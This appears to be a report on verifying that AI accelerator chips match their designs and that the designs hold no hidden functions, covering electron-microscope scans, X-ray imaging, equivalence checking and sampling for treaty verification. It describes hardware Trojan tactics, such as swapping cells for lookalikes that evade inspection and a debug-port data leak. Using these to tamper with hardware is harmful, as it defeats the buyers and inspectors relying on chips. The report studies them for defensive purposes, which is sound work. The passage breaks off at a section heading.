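# Verifying that an AI chip matches its design and verifying that the design can be trusted

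## Whether a chip matches its design, and whether the design can be trusted

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU), which fills AI data centres. Most people who rely on these chips had no part in making them. If they want more than the vendor's word, they need to find out whether the physical chip matches its design and whether the design can be trusted. A trustworthy design has the properties its users need and contains no hidden functions, such as one that leaks their data or shuts the chip down on a signal from outside.

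Showing that a chip matches its design doesn't show that the design can be trusted, because a foundry, the factory that manufactures chips, will reproduce a hidden function as accurately as the rest of the design. This hardly matters for a company that designs its own chips. It matters most when the designer is under suspicion, such as a foreign vendor, or a rival state that has signed an agreement on AI and offers its own chips as evidence that it complies.

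The contrast goes back at least to January 2013, when chip engineers, software researchers and government officials met for a workshop in Arlington, Virginia. The workshop's report came from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body of computing researchers, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an industry consortium that pays for university research. *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors* says that companies spend heavily on answering "Does the chip do what it was designed to do?" and much less on answering "Does it do anything else?"

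### From specification to silicon

CCC and SRC describe a process that takes 12 to 24 months and hundreds of engineers, usually at several companies around the world. The chip goes through a series of forms, each derived from the one before.

| Form of the chip | What it is | Who controls it | Who else could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A description of what the chip should do, often hundreds or thousands of pages of prose | The designer's architects | Insiders at the designer |
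| HDL source | Text in a hardware description language, from which software generates the circuit | The designer's engineers | Outside firms that supply ready-made blocks; anyone with access to the files |
| Netlist | The list of logic gates and their connections | The designer, using synthesis software | The makers of that software; insiders |
| Layout | The geometric drawing of every layer | The designer, using placement and routing software | The makers of that software; the foundry, when it adjusts the drawing |
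| Masks | The patterns through which light prints each layer | Usually a specialist mask company | The foundry |
| Silicon | The finished chip in its package | The foundry, then an assembly and test company | Anyone who handles the chip in transit |
| Firmware | Low-level software that runs the chip's internal controllers | The designer and the suppliers of blocks | Whoever can sign updates |

Some of these forms are easier to tamper with than others. CCC and SRC judge that an attacker can get into design files more easily than into a production line, and that changes at the design stage may be difficult to detect, while changes at the factory are simpler and more likely to show up in testing. They add that foundries alter layouts to make them manufacturable, and that the designer may not always know. A discrepancy between chip and layout is therefore weak evidence of malice. They also worry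 about firmware, because it has a great deal of unchecked control over the hardware and is so obscure that reading its source is unlikely to help.

The checking is also uneven. Engineers use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof by software, to show that the HDL source and the netlist describe the same function. They check the layout against the source with a mixture of proof and simulation. In 2013, they did little of this for the HDL source itself, and mostly ran it against examples of the behaviour they expected. Those tests are the only serious obstacle to a hidden function introduced in the source, because every later check compares a lower form of the chip with the source, and a function present in both will pass.

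### Two claims about one chip

Write C for a particular chip, D for the design that its maker discloses, and P for the policy, meaning the list of requirements that somebody relying on the chip wants it to meet. There are two claims to establish:

- C ≡ D: the chip behaves as the design describes.
- D ⊨ P: everything the design allows is consistent with the policy.

Together they give C ⊨ P, the chip satisfies the policy, which is what the person relying on it wanted to know. If only D ⊨ P holds, the foundry may have added something to a sound design. If only C ≡ D holds, the chip is an exact copy of something that nobody has vouched for. (Such a chip could still turn out harmless, if a manufacturing fault happened to cut the one wire that the hidden function needed, but no one could infer that from the design.)

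Checking that a chip matches its design covers only that chip, and a buyer can generalise to the rest of the shipment only by sampling. A design needs to be verified as trustworthy only once, but any flaw in it is present in every copy, and a vendor can seldom repair hardware after manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

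Much of the difficulty is in choosing P. A specification describes what a chip should do but, as CCC and SRC observe, leaves out what it should not do. Architects often keep their early models vague about security on purpose, to avoid constraining the engineers who work on the design later. Anyone who uses the specification alone as P will accept every design that does what the specification describes, whatever else the design does.

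P therefore has to contain prohibitions, such as a rule that secret data entering at one point never reaches a certain output. CCC and SRC borrow this kind of rule from software research, where people can prove it without a full account of what the program is for. That is encouraging for large accelerators, since nobody has a complete formal account of what one is for. But it is harder to prove that a chip never does something than to prove that it can. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same asymmetry for states. A government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of several kinds.

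The first claim also depends on what "behaves" covers. A chip draws power and gives off heat, and CCC and SRC warn that electrical and thermal responses outside the specification can reveal what the chip is doing. They see the same risk in inputs for which the specification fixes no response. If D doesn't specify the response to some input, C can respond with a secret key and still match D.

### A unit that adds correctly and leaks

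A multiply-accumulate unit is a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An AI accelerator consists largely of copies of this circuit. A designer could hide a function in a unit that takes two 32-bit numbers at a time. The unit would still compute every total correctly, but after one particular 64-bit input it would also copy the data it is holding to a debug port, a connection that engineers use to look inside a chip during development.

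An inspector who compares the finished chip with its layout, layer by layer, will find a perfect match, because the extra circuit is in the layout. Testing the unit with random inputs is also unlikely to expose the circuit. There are 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so the chance that a trillion random tests include the trigger is about 5 in 100 million. Even a test that did include it would probably count as a pass unless the tester was also watching the debug port, since the unit returns the right total.

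Testing every input for this trigger would take one unit about 585 years at a billion tests a second, but a million units sharing the work would need about five hours. However, the designer can lengthen the trigger far more easily than the tester can add machines. Requiring two successive inputs, for example, multiplies the work by 1.8 × 10^19. CCC and SRC conclude that testing against expected behaviour is good enough for ordinary correctness but generally cannot detect functions deliberately tied to very specific conditions.

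The leak is easiest to see in the HDL source. Suppose P includes the rule that no data leaves through the debug port unless the owner has switched debugging on. Given the source and this rule, a proof tool has a good chance of finding an input that breaks the rule in a circuit this small. But someone must first think of the rule, and whoever holds the source must share it.

"Faithful execution", a common phrase in discussions of trustworthy hardware, can mean two things here, and the leaking unit passes on both. It can mean a physical match between a chip and its design (C ≡ D), which people check by examining the chip or watching its manufacture. It can also mean a computational match between an output and a program, where the output is the right result for the given code and data. People check this by repeating the calculation or demanding a mathematical proof of it. Either match can hold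 without the other. A chip that matches its design can still return a wrong number when a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory, and a chip can return right answers for years even if a foundry has secretly altered it.

A computational match does not rule out additional operations. Harack and colleagues note this limit in verifiable computing, the family of methods for proving that a computation took place. Such a proof does not show that the chip did nothing else at the same time, so it would be valid even if the chip had also leaked data by copying it to the debug port.

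### Bugs and backdoors

The same leak could be an accident. For example, a debug connection that engineers built on purpose might stay reachable by mistake. CCC and SRC use "bug" for an error or flaw in software or a circuit that causes an incorrect or unintended result. They use "hardware Trojan" for an intentional and malicious change or addition to a circuit, made during design or manufacture. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives somebody access or control, and a deliberate backdoor in hardware is a kind of Trojan. CCC and SRC consider bugs a more likely source of vulnerabilities than Trojans.

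Whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental does not affect whether D ⊨ P holds. If data can leave through the debug port against the owner's wishes, the design fails.

Whether a flaw is a bug or a backdoor matters a lot when searching for it. Nobody chose where a bug would lie, so a broad spread of tests has a fair chance of finding it, and the designer is also looking for it because they want to sell working chips. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses its trigger to avoid the tests. If the designer planted it, the designer's own test results are very weak evidence that the design can be trusted.

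Calling a Trojan a modification assumes that a version of the circuit without it exists. Hardware engineers call a trusted version a golden reference. If the foundry is the suspect, the disclosed design can serve as one. But if the designer included the hidden function from the first draft, no such version ever existed, and the buyer can only check the design against P. A competent author would also make a backdoor look like a plausible mistake, so a buyer who finds the leak learns that the design violates the policy but, even with the source, may never learn whether the violation was deliberate.

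### When the designer is the suspect

Baker and colleagues address this case when they ask how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They call the party that makes a claim the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. They observe that hardware security research often, though not always, treats the manufacturer or the assembly and test company as untrusted. The designer is therefore trusted in much of this work. If the designer is untrusted too, the Verifier has to establish both that the chip matches the claimed design and that the design is free of backdoors.

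An untrusted designer causes further trouble that is easy to overlook:

- The designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates, so the Verifier needs a way to revoke it. The Verifier also needs assurance about how the chip's secret keys came into being.
- In remote attestation a device makes a signed statement about the firmware and software it is running, and the Verifier compares the statement with reference values. If the designer's values are suspect, Prover and Verifier may have to produce their own together.
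- The published performance figures may be false. A Verifier who uses a chip's rated speed to work out how much computing a state has done would then get the wrong answer.

Baker and colleagues think all of these problems may be resolvable, and they offer fairly concrete remedies for those involving keys, reference values and performance figures. Key revocation, for example, is already a common function of cryptographic systems. For hidden functions in a disclosed design, they list formal verification of a narrow design, red teaming (in which experts play the attacker) and ordinary test cases. They consider all three technically challenging when the aim is strong assurance. If the search finds a flaw in the hardware, they mostly suggest using another verification method or not using the vulnerable hardware.

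Baker and colleagues' list of open research problems includes the task of deciding whether a scan of a chip's layout corresponds to its HDL source. For the design itself, they call for new, open-source designs for the parts of the chip that enforce security, heavy vetting of those designs, and their adoption in leading AI chips. They do not list searching an existing accelerator from end to end for hidden functions as a separate task. This choice of priorities is reasonable, since a small new block is far easier to vet than a whole accelerator, but it leaves the rest of the chip unaddressed. They also caution that a Verifier would have to confirm that an open-source security block really works as part of the chip and is not a decoy.

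The problem is still open partly because few people have needed an answer. According to Baker and colleagues, most of the challenges on their list were receiving little or no work as of early 2025, because they involve a scenario in which the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all collude under one government's direction. A large fraction of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually consider.

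Secrecy is another obstacle, because nobody can check D ⊨ P without seeing D. Harack and colleagues expect leading foundries and designers, and their home governments, to strongly resist any mutual checking that would expose trade secrets. Baker and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They note reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, which would reduce the harm from disclosing them, and they suggest confidential forms of disclosure. However, these run on computers that the Verifier needs some independent reason to trust.

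Verification is also difficult in itself, even when the parties cooperate. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), written for the US National Science Foundation, calls design verification perhaps the most significant challenge in chip design today. It predicts that AI-generated designs will add to the challenge, because more designs require more verification. Waiting to test the finished chip would help little, according to the report, because engineers can no longer observe or control its internal signals as they could in simulation. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey with accelerators as its main example, starts from the related concern that vulnerabilities introduced before fabrication can go undetected until the chip is in use.

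### Who needs a trustworthy design, and who can do without

A buyer who distrusts the vendor needs the design to satisfy a policy that forbids leaks and remote shutdown (D ⊨ P). A cloud customer with valuable models or data, who never sees the chip, also needs D ⊨ P, but with a policy that nobody else, including the cloud operator, can read what the customer sends. The customer's main evidence is likely to be an attestation, which comes from hardware the vendor designed.

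Verifying a chip and its design is hardest for parties to an international agreement. Baker and colleagues consider strong hardware security measures most necessary where the hardware comes from untrusted suppliers and the Prover operates it. Both conditions would probably hold if a state's own AI chips had to keep the records that prove its compliance. The chips would then have to be unable to do large-scale work without recording it truthfully, and one undocumented operating mode would be enough to defeat that requirement.

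These policies can also conflict. Baker and colleagues discuss a proposed chip that refuses to run workloads that break the agreed rules. A Verifier might insist on such a lock. To the owner, however, a circuit that can stop the chip on another state's authority looks very much like the remote shutdown that the buyer's policy was meant to forbid. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the risk of adversarial use and mention that requiring several parties to approve any enforcement could mitigate it. Inspecting D cannot settle a disagreement about P, so rival states would have to negotiate the policy before their engineers could check anything against it.

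Many people don't need to verify that the design can be trusted. A company that designs its own accelerators mainly needs to know that the foundry built what it ordered, and so does a buyer who trusts the designer but worries about the factory. Baker and colleagues add that anyone who trusts the designer to have checked the layout against the HDL source can skip that comparison too.

A Verifier that runs the checks on its own machines has simpler options, such as buying from suppliers it trusts. It could also run the same computation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results. A backdoor that changes one device's results would then show up as a disagreement, unless the suppliers had coordinated. The comparison would miss the leaking multiply-accumulate unit, because its totals match those of the other devices, so this method suits a user who needs correct answers but doesn't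 need to keep the data secret.

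## Scanning finished chips and matching them to their source code

The most direct way to check whether a chip matches its design is to open it and compare what is inside with the layout. Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues at research institutes in Germany and Belgium worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office on one of the few public tests of this method, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023).

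### Forty changes to four chips

Engineers usually have software build a digital chip's circuit out of standard cells instead of drawing each transistor themselves. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation or store a single bit. The layout records which type of cell belongs in each position. If someone at the foundry replaces a few cells with other types, the chip computes something different, even though nearly all of it still matches the layout.

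Moos had designed several chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). These numbers label generations of manufacturing technology, or nodes, and smaller numbers mean finer structures. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes how the team used four of these chips in a test. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered his design files, which left 40 small differences between the files and the chips. The blue team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

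The blue team used chemical and mechanical methods to expose the lowest layers of each chip, where the standard cells are. They worked from the back, so they didn't have to strip away the metal wiring one layer at a time. They then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope, which builds up an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. The picture of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 images, and the area they searched contains about 571,000 cells.

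Software then aligned the pictures with the layout, cut out each cell and compared it with a sample picture of the cell type expected at that position. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), which later reanalysed the data, reports that the software first compared the pictures as a whole. If the result was unclear, it compared the patterns of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It flagged any cell whose score fell on the wrong side of a threshold chosen for that chip.

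The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three it missed were on the 28 nm chip. It examined more than 1.5 million cells and raised about 500 false alarms, roughly one per 3,000 cells, which is few enough for people to check by eye. Dorschel and colleagues break down the results for the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, alongside the results of their own method on the same images.

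| Node | Cells swapped | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

At 28 nm, the original method missed half of the swapped cells and had most of its false alarms there. Puschner and his colleague Steffen Becker thought better pictures might solve this. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. Ruhr University Bochum quotes Becker as saying that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would raise the detection rate, and that machine learning could probably improve the software enough to catch the missed changes.

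Even without these improvements, the machines for preparing and imaging samples cost several million dollars, according to *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026). The computing costs much less. Dorschel and colleagues ran their whole analysis on a laptop. The 28 nm chip took about a day, plus two to four hours of manual review, and they report a similar running time for Puschner's software.

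The pictures show only the chip's lowest layers, so the comparison would miss a change made only in the wiring above them.

### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues published their pictures, design files and software. Dorschel and colleagues used these to investigate whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to suppress dust and noise, and reduced each type to the positions of its vias. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. A pair scored 1 if all the vias coincided and 0 if none did.

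The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older nodes and 0.5 for the 28 nm node, so the cells at 28 nm are more alike. Five pairs of cells at 28 nm had identical via patterns, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The 65 nm node had no identical pairs but several that were very close. An inspector who relies on vias cannot tell apart two cells with identical via patterns, however good the images are.

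Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse at smaller nodes. This is a plausible guess, but they extrapolate from a single 28 nm library, while leading AI accelerators use much finer technology, and nobody has tested it publicly. It is still a reason to doubt that better microscopes alone will make up for smaller structures.

Their own software found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the original method had missed, but it also raised many false alarms at 65 nm, where it mistook bright blemishes for vias. It found every swap partly because of which cells had been swapped. The red team in 2023 had replaced cells more or less at random, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. To show what such an attacker could achieve, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor, with versions for 65 nm and 28 nm. They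 judged that an inspector with pictures of the same quality as those from 2023 would not see it. They never manufactured the altered processor, so they based this judgement on existing pictures of the same types of cell.

A designer can make a swapped cell stand out by telling the layout software not to use any cell that has a lookalike. When Dorschel and colleagues banned nine types of cell from their 28 nm design, the chip's area, timing and power each got worse by less than 0.05%. The designer has to do this before manufacture, so a Verifier could demand it for future accelerators but can't apply it to the millions already in data centres.

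All of these results assume that the designer is honest and that an attacker at the foundry only replaces cells with others from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unlimited control of the factory. Earlier researchers changed how circuits behave by altering the doping (the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties) without leaving obvious signs in the images. Some microscope techniques do reveal doping, but using them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

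### X-rays and intact chips

These tests destroyed every chip. If inspectors could see inside a chip without damaging it, they could check the same chips that go into the data centre. X-rays are the most promising way to see inside. In ptychographic tomography, researchers pass an X-ray beam through a sample at many positions and angles, record how the beam scatters, and compute a three-dimensional picture from the patterns.

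Until recently the method could resolve details of about 15 nm, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, which is too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. A group at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has since reached 4 nm. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, name the ability to image intact dies as one of the main advantages of X-rays over electron microscopes. (A die is the piece of silicon inside the package.)

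A whole chip is too large to scan in a practical amount of time at this speed. The best picture took 40 hours to record, though Laura Fattaruso reports in Physics Today that a brighter beam could in theory cut this to one hour. At the group's rate of about 14,000 resolution elements a second, 40 hours yields about 2 billion elements. If each is a cube with 4 nm sides, together they form a cube with sides of about 5 micrometres. The die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator measures 814 mm², about 33 million times the area of one face of that cube. Covering it would take roughly 150,000 years at 40 hours a scan, or 3,700 years at one hour a scan, even before allowing for the thickness of the chip.

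The X-ray source is another obstacle. According to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the X-rays came from the Swiss Light Source. This synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, occupies its own building, so inspectors can't install one at every port or data centre. Laboratory machines are much smaller but produce less sharp images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), a paper on laboratory X-ray imaging, cites resolutions of 100 to 150 nm for one type of machine, which also needs more destructive sample preparation. According to the same paper, synchrotrons will always be ahead on resolution and speed.

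For now, X-rays could help to examine a suspicious spot that some other method has already located, but they can't certify a whole accelerator.

### Recovering a circuit from pictures

The blue team in 2023 had a layout showing which cell to expect in each place. A Verifier who distrusts the designer also needs to match the silicon to the HDL source, because the source is the form of the design that people can realistically search for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues list this matching task as an open problem.

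The first half of the task is circuit extraction, which means working backwards from the physical chip to a netlist, the list of gates and their connections. Karadağ and colleagues divide the work into five stages:

1. Analysts remove the package, usually with acid. They often cut one chip in half to learn the thickness and material of each layer, and then strip the layers from other chips by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. The surface has to stay flat, and they have to stop before they damage the next layer.
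2. They photograph each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles.
3. Software stitches the tiles together and aligns the layers, so that each wire meets the right vias above and below it.
4. Other software identifies the wires, vias and parts of transistors in the pictures. People once did this by crawling over printed images.
5. A final program turns these shapes into gates and connections.

Mistakes at any stage end up in the netlist. The Paul Scherrer Institute says that advanced chips can hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, or over 80 billion on a die the size of the H100's. If the software misread one transistor in a million, the netlist for such a die would contain over 80,000 errors, and each could look like tampering until somebody checked it. At the 2023 false-alarm rate of one in 3,000, checking a billion cells would also produce about 330,000 false alarms.

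The public research is a long way from handling such chips. Karadağ and colleagues describe a widening gap between the technology academics study and the technology in use. They also tested the 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had published with their papers, and could reproduce the key results for only seven. National security agencies and specialised companies do much of the practical work and publish little, so governments may be able to do more than the literature suggests. But a rival government has no reason to believe a claim of greater ability without seeing the method work.

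Matching a chip to its source code is easier if the designer hands over the layout file too. Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier can then check separately that the silicon matches the disclosed layout, as Puschner and colleagues tried to do, and that the layout matches the netlist. The second check compares only files, so dust and blurred pictures can't affect it.

Baker and colleagues add that the layout must contain no analogue additions, which are components that act through gradual changes in voltage or charge and that a list of logic gates would leave out. Based on prior work, they suggest that delayering a limited part of the chip might reveal even these. They also suggest that inspectors may need to scan the memory holding the chip's startup firmware, since malicious firmware could misreport itself.

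### Proving that two circuits are equivalent

Even a perfect netlist won't resemble the HDL source, because synthesis software rearranges the logic to make it smaller and faster. The Verifier therefore has to determine whether two circuits that look very different compute the same thing, which engineers call equivalence checking.

The usual method is to join the two circuits on the same inputs. Write f₁(x), …, fₘ(x) for the outputs that the source prescribes for an input x, and g₁(x), …, gₘ(x) for the outputs of the recovered netlist. A third, much simpler circuit combines them into a single bit:

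M(x) = (f₁(x) ⊕ g₁(x)) ∨ … ∨ (fₘ(x) ⊕ gₘ(x))

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when the two bits beside it differ, and ∨ gives 1 when at least one of the bits it joins is 1, so M(x) is 1 exactly when the circuits give different outputs for x. The engineer uses a solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, to look for an x for which M(x) = 1. If the solver finds one, the engineer can see a specific input on which the circuits differ. If it proves that none exists, the circuits give the same outputs for every input.

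For example, suppose the source defines an output as "a AND b", while the netlist computes "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)". These look different, but M is 0 for all four combinations of a and b, so they are equivalent. If the foundry had put in an OR gate instead, the solver might return a = 1, b = 0, for which AND gives 0 and OR gives 1.

Anybody could check this by hand with two inputs. In a larger circuit, the solver can rule out huge groups of inputs at once by deduction, so a rare trigger offers much less protection against the solver than against random tests. Suppose the foundry had secretly added a leak with a 64-bit trigger to a clean multiply-accumulate unit. The extra gates would be in the netlist but not in the source, and the solver would have a good chance of returning the trigger.

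The check is more complicated for most circuits because they store bits in registers and use them in the next step, so their outputs also depend on past inputs. Engineers usually pair each register in one circuit with its counterpart in the other and compare the logic in between, which splits the problem into many smaller ones. A netlist recovered from pictures has no labels, so somebody has to work out the pairs. Even a designer whom the Verifier distrusts could supply them. A wrong pairing could make the proof fail, but it can't make circuits that differ pass the check if the solver also confirms that both start in matching states. Pairing is harder when the synthesis software has moved or merged registers, because the registers may no longer correspond one to one.

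Multipliers are another well-known difficulty because solvers often run out of time when the two circuits arrange the arithmetic differently. An AI accelerator contains many multipliers, but most are copies of a few designs, so an engineer could prove one copy of each design correct and then check that the others have the same gates and connections.

A complete proof would be strong evidence because it would show that the netlist does what the source says for every input. The Verifier would no longer need to trust the software that produced the netlist. It would still need to trust the solver, although some solvers can output their steps for a much smaller program to check. The proof would also depend on the pictures and on knowing what each standard cell does. Cell libraries typically contain hundreds of types, so people could examine each one. But nobody has publicly completed the whole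 process, from silicon to source, for a leading AI chip.

### Running the design tools again

Baker and colleagues mention a way to avoid circuit extraction. A Verifier could run the HDL source through the same design software that the designer used and check whether it produces the same layout. Inspectors would then compare the silicon with the Verifier's layout.

Chip layout software may not produce the same layout twice from the same source code. Placing billions of components perfectly is too hard, so the software searches for a good arrangement, often from a random starting point and with many processors working in parallel. If the processors finish in a different order, the result can change. Both layouts may implement the source correctly, yet a comparison between them would show differences almost everywhere. Baker and colleagues note that the software is non-deterministic for the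 sake of efficiency. Designers could avoid much of this variation by fixing the random numbers, the software version and the order of the steps. But they would need to do so when they first generated the layout, before anyone had asked them to prove that the chip matched its source, and they would probably lose some speed.

The Verifier would also need every other input to the original run, including the designer's settings, the foundry's cell library, and any changes engineers made by hand near the end. Outside suppliers sometimes deliver blocks as finished layouts, so the Verifier may have no source code to start from for those blocks.

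States negotiating over hardware worth many billions of dollars could afford the computing needed to rerun a chip's design work. Baker and colleagues cite a figure from Amazon's cloud business that designing a single modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. If a rerun took a month, it would use 14 to 72 million core-hours, which would cost $0.7 million to $3.6 million at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour.

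The more serious weakness is that the tools may be compromised. If the layout software adds a hidden circuit to every design it processes, the Verifier's rerun will add the same circuit and the two layouts will match. Dorschel and colleagues list subverted design software among the threats they leave out of their analysis. Equivalence checking does better because it compares the result with the source instead of repeating the process. A Verifier who reran the tools would therefore still want an equivalence check, preferably with a solver from a different supplier.

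### How long a scan takes

The electron microscope is the slowest part of the process. Imaging one layer of an 814 mm² die with pixels 5 nm wide, at 100 nanoseconds per pixel, would take about 38 days of beam time.

- The area is 8.14 × 10^14 nm² and each pixel covers 25 nm², which makes about 3.3 × 10^13 pixels.
- At 100 nanoseconds each, these take 3.3 million seconds, or about 38 days.

This leaves out the overlap between tiles, the time to move the sample and any repeated shots. At one byte per pixel, the images of the layer would take up about 33 terabytes.

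Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to Baker and colleagues, citing the chip-printing machine maker ASML. Scanning all of them at this resolution with one beam would take more than ten years. Inspectors could scan the upper layers faster by using larger pixels, since the wiring there is coarser, but one beam would still be far too slow.

Baker and colleagues propose to speed this up by working in parallel. With enough copies of the chip, inspectors could strip each copy down to a different layer and scan all the layers at once. They could also scan several copies of the same layer to help remove noise, and use many electron beams on each copy. As a sign that multi-beam machines are possible, Baker and colleagues point to equipment for writing photolithography masks that has 260,000 beams. A microscope with 100 beams would cut 38 days to about nine hours if it kept the same quality.

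Spreading the layers over many copies works well for recovering a design that all the copies share, but it can miss tampering in individual chips. If only some of the chips contain an altered layer, inspectors will notice only if they happen to scan that layer in one of those chips. With 100 layers and one layer scanned per chip, they would overlook 99 out of 100 altered chips. To look for this kind of tampering, inspectors need to scan every relevant layer of each chip in the sample.

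### How many chips to open

Because scanning destroys the chip, the Verifier can only examine a sample. Suppose that a fraction p of the chips has an alteration, that the Verifier picks n chips at random, and that an inspection always finds the alteration if it is there. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a sample of 300 chips, the result depends almost entirely on how many chips the cheater has altered.

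| Share of chips altered | Altered chips among 4 million | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

At $30,000 a chip, a sample of 300 costs $9 million in destroyed hardware, which is modest for an international agreement, but a sample of 300,000 costs $9 billion.

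These figures assume perfect inspection. If inspectors had only an even chance of recognising each altered chip, the chance of success in the first row would fall from 95% to 78%, and a sample of 600 would bring it back to 95%. But a larger sample helps only if the misses are random, such as those caused by a speck of dust on one chip. If the attacker has swapped a cell for one that looks identical, the inspectors will miss the swap in every chip they open.

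The Verifier also has to choose the sample, because a Prover who chose it could leave out the altered chips. The Verifier therefore needs to draw from the whole stock, including chips already in use at sensitive sites, or monitor the chips between the factory and the data centre.

### Whether finished chips can be verified at all

Harack and colleagues write that checking a finished chip doesn't appear to be technically feasible beyond a certain level of miniaturisation and complexity. They know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, and they are not sure that destructive methods would work at this scale either. Their example of a chip that people can image reliably has a single layer and much larger structures. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that had tested dozens of chips would have no guarantee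 about the others.

They conclude that states should either build advanced chips together, under mutual supervision, or keep such chips out of the part of a verification system that everyone has to trust. That part would instead use simpler chips that inspectors can check, which would reduce performance somewhat.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. Besides sampling and parallel scanning, they suggest that inspectors could scan only certain components, such as the security module that holds the chip's keys and enforces its rules, which would be much faster. If the module occupied 1 mm², scanning one layer would take about 67 minutes at the same pixel size and speed, and 100 layers would take less than five days. Thirty microscopes could then scan a sample of 300 chips in under seven weeks, not counting preparation.

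The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Baker and colleagues also describe delayering, scanning and circuit verification as technically challenging if the aim is strong assurance. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can significantly constrain a cheater who has to modify a broad range of hardware. Their main objection concerns cases where one altered chip is enough to cheat, such as a chip that lets an outsider into a group of machines that share unencrypted data. The last row of the table shows that no affordable sample would protect against that.

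Whether scanning a sample of chips is enough depends on what the cheater needs to do. A state hiding a large training run would need unrecorded work from thousands of chips. If each of them had to be altered, the altered chips would make up a noticeable share of the stock, and scanning a few hundred or a few thousand chips could deter the state. A spy who wants one copy of a valuable model may need only one altered chip, which a sample of that size might not include.

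If inspectors scan only the security module, they also need a reason to believe that the rest of the chip can't bypass it. Even a perfect scan of the module won't reveal whether another circuit can read the keys or switch the module off. To find out, the inspectors would need the design of the whole chip, or at least of everything connected to the module.

On present evidence, Harack and colleagues are right about complete leading-edge accelerators. The smallest chip in the public tests was at 28 nm, and the first method missed half of the swapped cells on it. Baker and colleagues' approach looks feasible for a small module if the designer has laid it out for inspection, without lookalike cells, and if cheating would require altering many chips. Harack and colleagues suggest research on the practical limits of checking finished chips. A useful next step would be to repeat the 2023 experiment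 on a security module made with current technology, with a red team that chooses its changes carefully.

### The leaking unit under inspection

Suppose all of these methods worked perfectly, and a Verifier applied them to the multiply-accumulate unit whose designer built in a leak to the debug port. If the inspectors scanned 300 chips, every one would match the disclosed layout, because the leak is part of that layout.

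The analysts then extract a netlist, which includes the gates that recognise the trigger and copy the data. They use the solver to compare the netlist with the HDL source, and it proves that the two circuits agree on every input. Both send the data to the debug port when they receive the trigger. The Verifier also reruns the design tools with the original settings and gets the same layout, which also contains the leak.

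The unit has passed every check, and each result is correct. The Verifier now knows that the HDL source accurately describes the chip. That source contains the leak, but someone would still have to find it.

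## Searching a disclosed accelerator design for hidden behaviour

Once a Verifier knows that the source code describes the chip, someone has to search the code for hidden behaviour. Few outsiders have been able to try this on an AI accelerator, because designers keep their source code secret. The Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) is an exception. Nvidia has published its HDL source, so anyone can test a search method on it.

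NVDLA is a block that chip designers can build into a larger chip to run trained neural networks. Its large version has about 16 million logic gates, according to *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021). At roughly four transistors per gate, that is 64 million transistors, less than a thousandth of the number on an H100, a leading data-centre GPU. A method that can't handle NVDLA is therefore unlikely to work on an H100.

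### A security review of one module

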